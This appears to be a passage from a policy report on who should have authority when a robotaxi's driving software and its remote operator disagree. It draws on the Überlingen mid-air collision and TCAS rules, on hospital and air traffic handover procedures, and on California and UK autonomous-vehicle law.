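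Cities hold the data on blocked emergency crews. Ambulances and fire engines usually report their positions to dispatchers, so researchers could match those records with the positions of stationary driverless cars and look for unexpected delays. They would also need to count delays caused by human drivers in the same way and compare the two rates per mile driven.

Estimating how many injuries the stops prevented is harder. Engineers could replay recorded stops in simulation to see what would have happened if the vehicle had continued, or moved to a better place first. They should include cases where the software missed a person or an object, and add the correct positions by hand from the recordings. If they relied on the software's record of the scene, a replay of the Cruise collision would show a car pulling over safely with nobody underneath.

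## How aviation settled conflicts between controllers and onboard collision warnings

Two airliners on a collision course cannot stop while someone decides what to do, and their pilots may receive one instruction from an air traffic controller and the opposite instruction from an onboard collision warning computer. Aviation now has a fixed rule that pilots follow the computer in this conflict. The rule became clear only after a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Germany in 2002 that killed 71 people. This is the closest precedent for disagreements between a remote operator and a vehicle's onboard system.

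### How the onboard computer chooses a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which official documents also call ACAS, works independently of controllers and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders automatically reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest together, which is roughly

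time = distance / closing speed

Shortly before the German collision, the two aircraft were 12 km apart and closing at about 1,350 km/h, which left 32 seconds.

TCAS repeats this calculation every second and issues a warning if both the time and the vertical gap are too small. At high altitude, a *traffic advisory* alerts the pilots about 48 seconds before the closest approach. A *resolution advisory* follows at about 35 seconds and orders a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb", which the pilots then fly. TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres because it can't measure the direction of other aircraft precisely enough to base a turn on. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

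The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, described the limits of TCAS in a 2002 letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it issues no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground. Warnings about the ground or sudden changes in wind take precedence over it.

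### Two sound orders and one collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of one controller in Zurich. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport, using a second screen and a second radio frequency, while his colleague rested. Technicians had disconnected his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines, and the lines were not restored until a minute before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes beforehand but could not reach him by phone.

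The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller began ordering the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev began to descend. In the same second, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
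| 34 | The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS had ordered a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it |
| 22 | TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", but the controller did not notice the message |
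| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster, but it kept descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Either order would have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same one. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the TCAS orders would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

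The controller could not have known about the TCAS orders when he spoke, because nothing transmitted them to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it could not show the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported the descent 23 seconds after receiving the order, but part of their message overlapped with a call from the Airbus. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had resolved the conflict, and turned back to the Airbus. An alarm had sounded once in the control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

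The documents the Tupolev crew had help explain their choice. Their flight manual treated controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS orders. ICAO's operating procedures left the decision to the pilots' best judgement. A training document that ICAO had circulated in 1997 told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, but the main procedures did not repeat this. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

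The same conflict had already occurred near Yaizu in Japan on 31 January 2001, between two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747. The 747's crew obeyed, although TCAS had instructed them to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other after the 747's captain dived, and 100 people on the 747 were injured. Unlike at Überlingen, the controller's order was itself a mistake, but the danger again came from mixing instructions from the controller and TCAS.

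### The rule that followed

The Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, 11 days after the collision at Überlingen. ICAO wrote to governments in August, then strengthened its operating procedures in 2003. Under the amended text, ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) must:

- "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction;
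- "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA";
- tell the controller about it as soon as their workload allows;
- return promptly to the controller's instruction once the conflict is over.

Before Überlingen, ICAO already required that a controller who had received a pilot's report of a manoeuvre in response to an onboard collision warning "shall not attempt to modify the aircraft flight path". This rule could not help at Überlingen because it applied only if the controller knew about the manoeuvre. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) therefore proposed studying whether aircraft could send their advisories to the ground automatically. BFU recommended developing such a link.

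Responsibility shifts along with authority. Under the British version of the rule, in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the controller stops being responsible for keeping an aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre once it leaves its cleared path to follow TCAS, or the pilot reports an advisory. The controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again only after acknowledging that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or after the crew acknowledges a new one.

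Pilots keep some discretion. ICAO excuses them from following a TCAS advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and a stall warning takes priority over TCAS. But a pilot who ignores an advisory can put both aircraft at greater risk than if the pilot's own aircraft had no TCAS. According to ICAO's training material, the other aircraft's TCAS has fewer manoeuvres available because it has already coordinated with an aircraft that is not following its advisory.

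Giving TCAS priority also has risks. A paper submitted to ICAO's 2003 air navigation conference warned that TCAS can react when there is no real danger, and that the resulting manoeuvre may create a new conflict. This is one reason pilots must deviate no further than the advisory requires.

### How often pilots obey

Crews have not reliably followed onboard collision warnings, even though the rule is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from the core of European airspace to examine how crews responded in 1,184 events over 12 months. Among advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, crews had responded correctly to only 38% by the eighth second. In 58% of cases, they had not followed the advisory or had flown in the opposite direction.

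Eight seconds is a demanding test because a pilot who only just meets ICAO's training standard needs about that long to reach the usual rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The standard gives pilots five seconds to begin a manoeuvre and assumes a vertical acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, which takes another three seconds to produce that rate. The Boeing's captain at Überlingen followed his advisory, yet his aircraft needed about 14 seconds to reach the required rate. After 12 seconds the European results were much better, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and the share of excessive reactions had doubled.

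Pilots report fewer failures to follow advisories than radar data shows. *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. A larger survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, found a figure of 15%, and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction to the advisory. The survey and radar figures can both be accurate because the surveys depend on what pilots remember and admit, while the radar study also counted slow or weak responses.

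The most common reason pilots gave was that they could see the other aircraft. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that appearances can mislead, particularly at night. A remote operator could make a similar mistake by watching one pedestrian on camera while the car brakes for another.

Some crews had also switched off resolution advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying in a mode that gives only traffic alerts. The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so it cannot show how many failures were deliberate.

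Manufacturers have responded by automating more of the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering, to help crews fly the advisory accurately. An ADS would carry out its own avoidance manoeuvre, so pilots' slow reactions don't weaken the case for giving it priority. If anything, they strengthen it by showing the risk of relying on a person to carry out an urgent order.

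### Reversing an order that has gone wrong

At Überlingen, TCAS kept issuing climb advisories to the Tupolev and descend advisories to the Boeing although both were descending. The version on board could reverse an advisory, for instance by changing the Boeing's to a climb, but only if the aircraft had already swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet, among other conditions. These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which could have made pilots distrust the system. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so the swap never happened.

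Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. The BFU reports that in a simulation of the Überlingen encounter, the modified system issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The change became part of TCAS version 7.1, which European rules made compulsory from December 2015.

Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing advisory "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", which names the result the pilots should achieve. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus crew who received the old advisory while climbing. It meant that they should climb more slowly, but they climbed much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft.

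A vehicle that can overrule its operator needs a similar ability to change its plan when someone acts unexpectedly. If the software overrules the operator to pull left around a stopped van, and the van's driver then pulls out, the software should abandon the maneuver.

### How much of the precedent carries over to roads

Three reasons for trusting TCAS over a controller also appear in the companies' case for an onboard veto, but they do not apply equally to roads.

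The argument that the onboard system should prevail because its data is fresher is weaker for autonomous vehicles than for aircraft. The Zurich controller's radar picture could be 12 seconds old, while TCAS recalculated every second. Motional's remote agents see video about 0.3 seconds old, which is recent enough for judging a closed lane or a parked bus.

The lack of time to respond is a stronger reason to let the onboard system decide on roads than in the air. Pilots have up to 35 seconds to respond to an advisory, but a car may take less than two seconds to reach a pedestrian who steps out, which is too short for a remote order to arrive.

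Pilots had a strong reason to obey TCAS because it coordinates its orders to both aircraft, while a controller directing one aircraft cannot take account of an order TCAS has just given the other. This reason barely applies to cars. When a car's software steers left to avoid a cyclist, nothing instructs the cyclist to go right. A few vehicles could exchange plans by radio, but pedestrians and most drivers could not.

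TCAS also has a much narrower task than an ADS. It works with distances it measures and altitudes that other aircraft report, and unlike an ADS, it doesn't need to recognise what an object is. Its success is therefore good evidence for letting a vehicle refuse to drive into something its sensors have clearly detected, but poor evidence for letting the vehicle overrule a person about how to interpret a scene.

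A pilot can reject a TCAS order that would stall the aircraft. In a driverless car, a single software system may detect the danger, choose the manoeuvre and carry it out, with nobody in the vehicle to reject it. A separate onboard controller could partly replace the pilot's check, for example by blocking a swerve that would take the car off the road.

The largest difference between cars and aircraft is that a car can usually stop. The two crews at Überlingen had to move apart, so someone had to decide who would climb and who would descend. Most disputes between a remote operator and an ADS are about whether to move or stay still, and the rule that either side may stop the car settles them without deciding who is right. A car faces the aviation problem only where standing still is dangerous, such as on a railway line, or when it is already swerving to avoid a collision.

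Aviation also benefits from having one rule for everyone. If some airlines had told crews to follow TCAS and others to follow the controller, coordination would have failed whenever aircraft from the two groups were on a collision course. The seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry have different rules about what remote staff may do. These differences matter less on roads, where vehicles do not coordinate evasive maneuvers, but they still affect police officers and firefighters, who cannot know whether a stop order from a control room will hold a particular company's car in place.

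### A priority, a notice and an end

A priority rule for vehicles has to be in force before any dispute begins, since neither side has time to negotiate during one. It could add a first level to the asymmetric rule described earlier:

1. When a collision is imminent, the ADS brakes or steers to avoid it, whatever the operator has ordered.
2. Otherwise, the vehicle obeys an operator's order to stop, including any instructions about where to stop.
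3. The vehicle begins a disputed movement only if both sides agree to it.

If a stop order arrived while the car was swerving around a truck, the car would finish the swerve and then stop. The first level has to be narrow, or the software could use it to bypass the second. It should apply only when a collision is expected within the next few seconds, and end when that danger has passed. It would not have justified the Cruise robotaxi pulling over, because the collision had already happened.

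The remote operator also needs to know at once when the vehicle has overridden an order. At Überlingen, this depended on a busy crew finding a gap on the radio to tell the controller. A car can send this notice automatically, and over a working link it should arrive in well under a second. The notice should identify the order the car is refusing, the object or fault that caused the refusal, and what the car is doing instead. Without the last item, an operator who sees the car turn unexpectedly may send a second order that makes things worse, as the Zurich controller did when he repeated his instruction to descend.

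An operator may miss a notice. In Zurich, the alarm sounded once and went unheard, and BFU afterward recommended that such alarms continue until the controller acknowledges them. A control room could apply the same rule to override notices. The operator's screen could also block new movement commands until the operator acknowledges the notice, but the stop button should keep working throughout.

Operators may stop paying attention to these notices. TCAS advisories are rare. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) gives about 9 million flight hours for the year of the European study, so the 1,184 events amount to roughly one every 7,600 hours. A remote agent who answers several requests an hour could see more refusals in a month than a pilot sees advisories in a career. Routine refusals, such as waiting for a cyclist before following a suggested path, should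 therefore appear quietly on the screen, and only an override of a stop order or of a manoeuvre in progress should sound an alarm.

When a collision warning ends, pilots report "clear of conflict" and return to the controller's last instruction. This works because the assigned altitude is usually still a sensible place to fly half a minute later. On a street, permission to move should lapse when the onboard system overrides the operator, and the operator should have to renew it. A stop order should take effect again as soon as the danger has passed. If the operator does not acknowledge the car's report that the override is over, the car should not assume that it has permission to continue the disputed manoeuvre.

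## How medicine and air traffic control hand over responsibility

A priority rule settles a disagreement only after the operator and the vehicle have each reached a decision. Things can go wrong earlier, when someone takes on a problem without the facts needed to judge it, or when two parties each assume the other is in charge. Hospitals and air traffic control rooms face both risks at every shift change, so they use set procedures for a handover, the transfer of responsibility along with the information needed to carry it out.

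### How one air traffic controller relieves another

Aircraft keep flying while one controller replaces another. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes four steps for the change in an appendix to *Air Traffic Control* (2026), its manual for controllers:

1. *Preview.* The incoming controller reads the status displays against a checklist, listens to the radio and matches the traffic with the flight information, then tells the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin.
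2. *Verbal briefing.* The outgoing controller covers the weather, the traffic and anything abnormal that the displays do not show. The incoming controller asks questions until the situation is clear.
3. *Transfer.* The incoming controller states or otherwise indicates that they have taken responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
4. *Review.* The outgoing controller looks for omissions and errors, checks whether the newcomer needs help, and then signs off.

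The outgoing controller remains responsible for the traffic until the transfer. Both controllers share responsibility for the quality of the briefing, and the incoming controller must resolve any open questions before accepting the position.

In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller compares the start of a handover between controllers to a pilot listening to an airport's recorded information broadcast. The incoming controller learns the routine facts on their own, so the conversation with the outgoing controller can focus on what is unusual.

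The FAA blames major problems on controllers who rely on memory without a routine to support it. It revised its handover procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft, according to the FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011). The outgoing controller must now report which aircraft are in radio contact, unless the equipment already displays this. Since July 2026, both controllers have also had to refer to the checklist during the briefing.

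Nine air traffic organisations described their handover practices in *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, published by SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. Some make the outgoing controller stay for a fixed period after the transfer. One tells controllers not to take over during a critical task, such as when an aircraft is about to land and another is still on the runway. Several found that controllers avoid checklists that are too long. The organisations cite incidents as the reason for their rules but give no figures for how many errors the rules prevent.

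### Readback and the exchange of controls

A single instruction needs a quicker form of confirmation. The pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. Under the FAA manual, US Army controllers must answer every altitude that a pilot reads back, saying "affirmative" if it is right, or "negative" and the correct instruction if it is wrong.

Readback confirms only that a message arrived intact, so a wrong instruction can still pass the check. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen, for example, acknowledged an order to descend that conflicted with their onboard warning.

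Pilots sharing a cockpit hand over control with a set spoken exchange. The pilot who is flying says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the second has answered, so one of them is always flying the aircraft.

Permissions in aviation can also expire. A controller may give an aircraft a departure clearance that becomes void at a set time, and a pilot who has not taken off by then needs a new clearance. A robotaxi's permission to cross a solid line could have a similar time limit.

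### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospital doctors hand over many patients at once, often to a night doctor who has never met the patients. The I-PASS structure prompts the outgoing doctor to cover the same points for each patient. The examples below describe an invented case.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How closely the patient needs watching | "Stable, but keep an eye on him" |
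| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the plan | "Four-year-old with pneumonia, admitted yesterday, on oxygen and improving" |
| Action list | What the incoming doctor has to do | "Check his oxygen level at 10 pm" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and the response | "If it falls below 90%, call the senior doctor" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor's own restatement | "He's improving. I'll check at 10 and call if he's below 90%" |

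The last part is a form of readback, but the doctor has to restate the case in their own words instead of repeating it, which is more likely to reveal a misunderstanding.

For *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS to trainee doctors at nine hospitals and measured errors before and after. The paediatric training programmes were in the United States and Canada and had between 36 and 182 trainees each, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. The trainees also received communication training, senior doctors observed them, and the hospitals ran a campaign to keep the new habits going.

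*Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* reports about 24 medical errors and four preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors in care) per 100 admissions before hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program. Errors then fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. That is roughly 18 errors and three preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before, according to WashU's *Medical errors drop with improved communication during hospital shift changes* (2014).

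The US government's health research agency, AHRQ, calls I-PASS the gold standard for clinical handovers. The nine-hospital study compared results before and after the programme was introduced, so other changes during that time, such as in staffing, record systems or the trainees' experience, may have contributed to the improvement. Using nine hospitals makes a local coincidence less likely but does not rule out a trend that affected all of them. The hospitals also introduced the five headings, the training and the observation together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the headings. A robotaxi company that copied only the headings onto a screen might not get the same result.

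Better handovers do not always lead to measurably healthier patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 705 written handovers over 18 months. Eight of the nine targeted elements improved, but readmissions and the tracked complications did not change significantly. These outcomes depend on much besides the handover, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, also found more complete handovers after the unit adopted I-PASS.

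### Handovers in the middle of an operation

The I-PASS study compares two ways of handing over. Research on anaesthesia compares how patients do when one anaesthetist replaces another during surgery with how they do when the same one stays throughout. For robotaxis, the anaesthesia research is more relevant to whether bringing in a person creates a risk of its own.

*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies with about 1.07 million patients. The largest, by Jones and colleagues (2018), covered 313,066 major operations in Ontario, and anaesthetists handed over completely in 1.9% of them. After statistical adjustment, patients in these operations were 45% more likely to die and 25% more likely to have a major complication than the others.

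The only randomised trial, by Meersch and colleagues (2022), assigned 1,772 surgical patients in Germany to either a handover between anaesthetists or a single anaesthetist throughout. The odds of death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days were 11% lower with a handover, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 28% lower to 10% higher).

Confounding probably explains part of the disagreement. *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium* describes hospitals where the day shift ended at 4 pm and anaesthetists handed over any operations still running. Longer operations are therefore more likely to include a handover, and they are also riskier for other reasons. Even after adjusting for such factors, the study found more delirium in patients whose care was handed over.

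In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, handovers seemed harmful until the researchers accounted for the patients' other illnesses, the length of the operation and the time of day. Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, and in Ontario, where handovers were rare, some may have happened because the operation was going badly.

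A later Ontario study found a similar pattern in heart surgery. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* followed 102,156 patients, and those whose anaesthetist changed had about a 50% higher risk of death at 30 days and at one year. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a study this large, but confounding is still possible.

Zou and colleagues combined eight studies and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or complications by 44%. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the adjusted estimates for six of the studies range from 11% lower odds to 9% higher. A seventh study, with only 927 patients, found 44% higher odds, and the eighth is the Jones study. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so a single average means little.

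The trial deserves more weight than the pooled figure because random assignment deals with unrecorded differences between patients. Its result makes a large overall harm unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The anaesthetists may have handed over more carefully than usual because they were in a trial. A handover may lose information but also bring in someone more rested and attentive, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

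Comparisons of robotaxi trips with and without remote help, such as those involving Tesla's remote drivers, are confounded in the same way. The medical evidence gives moderate reason to structure handovers, but no strong reason to avoid them.

### One robotaxi request as a structured handover

Imagine a robotaxi that has stopped at a junction at 14:05:30 because a delivery truck is blocking its lane. A person in a yellow vest is standing beside the truck. The car could send an operator the following message, which adapts the medical structure:

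| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Stopped before the junction. No one in danger. Three vehicles waiting behind |
| What the car detects | A truck across the lane, stationary for 40 seconds, hazard lights on. A person in a yellow vest beside it |
| What it is unsure of | Whether the person is directing traffic |
| What it proposes | Pass the truck on the left at 5 mph, crossing the solid centre line for 20 metres |
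| What it will do without an answer | Stay stopped until 14:06:30, then turn right into the side street if the way is clear |
| Who has control | The ADS drives. The operator decides whether the car may cross the line. Either can stop it |
| Operator's readback | "The person is unloading, not directing traffic. Pass on the left and cross the line. Permission ends at 14:06:30" |

When the operator accepts the request, they become responsible for interpreting the person's role and deciding whether the car may cross the line, while the ADS remains responsible for driving. Acceptance should pause the countdown to the right turn, or the car might leave while the operator is studying the scene.

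The readback includes the reason for the permission, which a plain "yes" does not. If the operator thought the question was about the truck, the software could detect that the answer does not mention the person in the vest. The readback also avoids the problem with the Austin prompt, where a single "No" could answer either of two questions. If the person starts waving at traffic, the software can detect that the reason no longer holds and keep the car stopped.

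A second readback has to go from the car to the operator. Before moving, the car sends back the path it has calculated from the operator's answer, and the console draws that path over the video. If the operator meant "left of the truck" but the software has planned a route to the right, the operator can see the mistake and cancel.

Speaking the readback would take about ten seconds. Marking the person on the video and choosing "unloading" from a short list could be quicker. The console should not fill in the answer in advance, because the operator could then confirm it without looking.

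A prototype in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) already has some of these features. When a car reports an unclear situation, an operator clicks "Accept" to take responsibility for the case. The console then shows the live video and the question "Can vehicle proceed?". An operator who clicks yes must check a list of prerequisites before the console marks the task as complete and logs it. The checklist is useful, but the question still calls for a yes/no answer, and the published steps do not include watching the car afterwards, as an outgoing air traffic controller would do after a handover.

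### When an operator's shift ends

Most robotaxi requests should end within minutes, so an operator at the end of a shift can usually finish the open case and stop accepting new ones. A handover makes sense only for a long case, such as a car stuck behind a fire scene. The car should be stationary, and the replacement operator should have watched the recording of how it got there before the briefing begins.

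The incoming operator needs both the car's log and the outgoing operator's account. The log records that the car has been stopped for 12 minutes and that the outgoing operator rejected two routes. But the outgoing operator may be the only one who knows that a firefighter expects to clear the hose by three o'clock.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to combine a person's report with system records. People worked on a simulated task under time pressure and with interruptions, then wrote a report for an imagined successor. Software converted the report and the system's records into a common list of facts, matched facts about the same thing, and marked conflicts. A language model then wrote the handover from this list.

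In 13 test cases, the combined reports kept more useful information than either source alone. A language model given the same material without the matching step kept about as much useful information but included substantially more false statements. The researchers estimated each fact's usefulness from the time a successor would save by not having to rediscover it. They did not observe anyone taking over the task, so better reports may not lead to better decisions.

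For a control room, the most useful part is probably the record of where each fact came from. If the log records a hose across the road and the operator has noted that it is gone, the replacement operator should see both entries and check the video, because a summary that included only one would hide the disagreement.

Operators with no open case still have information to hand over, such as a police road closure or an area-wide permission that expires in half an hour. Control rooms should also stagger their shifts. SKYbrary warns against replacing both controllers at a position at once, because that leaves nobody who knows the situation.

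### Giving the driving back to the vehicle

After remote driving, the ADS has to resume the whole driving task. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a handover process based on expert interviews. Either the operator asks the vehicle to take over or the vehicle offers to. The operator then watches it drive, ready to intervene, before disconnecting. After remote assistance, the return can be automatic because the ADS has been driving throughout. The paper describes when to hand over as an open research question.

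The controllers' four steps fit this transfer well:

- For the preview, the ADS confirms its position, the condition of its sensors and a valid path.
- For the briefing, the operator lists what the ADS should still treat as true, such as a closed lane, and withdraws any temporary permissions. Otherwise the car might keep ignoring an object that the operator had deleted from its model of another street.
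- For the transfer, the ADS reports that it is driving, and the vehicle records the time. Tesla's crash filings show the need for such a record.
- For the review, the operator watches for a set distance. At 10 mph, ten seconds of watching covers about 45 metres, enough to see the car pass the original obstacle.

The pilots' formula works less well over a wireless link. If the ADS reported that it was driving but the message never arrived, the operator would still be steering a car that no longer responded to commands. An acknowledgement would help, but it could be lost too. Further messages can't remove the doubt, because the last one can always fail to arrive.

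Two pilots sitting side by side can see whose hands are on the controls. Because a remote operator is not in the vehicle, the vehicle needs to keep a single onboard record of who is driving and change it only at a standstill. If a message is lost, someone will be confused about who is driving, but the car will be stationary. Wolf and colleagues have the operator authorise the start as a separate step, so both sides have a chance to discover the confusion before the car moves.

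### Where the comparison fails

Controllers and doctors take minutes to hand over. The FAA tells controllers not to rush, but a remote operator often has to, because the waiting car may be blocking a street. On an ordinary day, the operator may still have time for a longer handover. In the earlier example of one request every 10 miles, ten extra seconds per request would raise a Waymo agent's busy time from about 17 minutes an hour to 23. During a citywide power failure, the control room would need a shorter handover.

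An order to stop should need no readback at all. The vehicle should obey first and confirm afterwards.

An incoming doctor might ask a colleague "what worries you about this patient?" and learn something that no checklist covers. A vehicle's software can answer only the questions its designers prepared for, such as which object is blocking a path. A language model could use the car's log to answer other questions, but Bishop and colleagues give reason to worry that its answers might be false. The car also cannot report an object it has missed. The operator should therefore look at the raw video before reading the car's description, or the description may shape what they see.

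Remote operators also start without knowing what happened earlier. A controller can watch the traffic for several minutes before taking over, and a doctor may have treated the same patient the day before. Automatically playing the video from ten seconds before the car stopped would help remote operators catch up, but it would take more time.

A relieved controller or doctor hands the whole job to someone with similar training, whereas in remote assistance the vehicle hands over one decision and keeps the rest. Telling the operator "you have control" would be misleading, because the operator cannot brake or steer. The console should instead name the decision that has passed to the operator. Shi and colleagues' proposed framework could help define that decision, since it covers who performs which part of the driving and how that changes over time.

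### Testing a protocol on remote operators

No published study appears to have tested a structured handover protocol in remote vehicle operation. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show operators recorded requests with either a yes/no prompt or the structured message, chosen at random, and measure wrong approvals and response times. Some messages should contain a planted error, such as leaving out a pedestrian, to test whether operators check the message or merely repeat it.

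Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the I-PASS study, but the experiment would need to be large. If operators wrongly approved 10% of difficult scenes with a yes/no prompt, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 2,400 scenes in each group. Eighty operators could cover the total of 4,800 by answering 60 scenes each, but the experiment would need somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar.

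## Who may order a stop in law, and who answers when it is refused

Only the law, not a control room's procedures, can force a manufacturer to build vehicles that stop when ordered to, or to pay when one fails to stop. Most legal systems have not dealt with either obligation directly. They set conditions for the vehicle, the remote staff and the insurance, and leave the manufacturer to decide what happens when the operator and the ADS disagree. Germany's rules on technical supervision are the clearest exception, and California's revised rules come close.

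### California's remote stop

California adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. Some took effect immediately and others follow in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote assistant more broadly than SAE does, also including a person who alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned its definition with SAE's after the industry objected to an earlier draft. The adopted text still treats a remote stop as part of assistance.

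Under a separate requirement, every remote assistant and remote driver must be able to bring the vehicle to "a controlled stop in its current travel path". The vehicle must then be able to stay stopped without performing any function in autonomous mode. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirement to commercial services.

Neither requirement mentions refusal, and the wording elsewhere is inconsistent. Remote staff "request" a minimal risk condition in one clause and trigger it in another. But a person who can only ask does not have the ability to stop a vehicle, so the most natural reading is that the vehicle must stop when told to. A short delay while the ADS finishes avoiding a collision would be sensible, and a company could argue for one, but the rules contain no such exception.

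Most of the companies did not mention a remote stop in their letters to Senator Markey, but any of them that runs driverless vehicles in California now needs one.

California has adopted only half of the asymmetric rule. Either side can stop the vehicle, but these requirements do not make the ADS wait for human consent before it moves again. A manufacturer must describe how it handles a vehicle in a minimal risk condition, including who does what, but it can choose the procedure. The remote stop would not have prevented the Cruise dragging in San Francisco, because that car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

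Remote assistants need a valid driving licence, along with training and certification for each type of request they handle. The rule requires the company to record where the licence was issued but does not require it to come from a particular country, so it does not clearly exclude Waymo's agents in the Philippines. Remote drivers also need a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record.

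Applicants for driverless permits must give the department their average and maximum latency and describe how they tested the system at those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey neither figure.

The manufacturer must also prove, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause. This protects victims from a company that cannot pay, but it does not determine whether the software or the remote worker was at fault. That distinction matters less for permits, because the department can refuse one over any act or omission by the manufacturer's employees or contractors that makes its vehicles an unreasonable risk.

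### How other legal systems divide authority

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Much of it depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, one company answers for how an authorised vehicle drives. On journeys with no human in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act does not settle whether the vehicle may refuse that operator's order.

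Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 discourages companies from having a remote worker watch one car continuously, ready to press a stop button. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention in the driving, so such a worker might take the car outside that definition. California's definition requires only that the vehicle be *capable* of driving without monitoring, so a company there can add a watcher without changing the vehicle's legal status.

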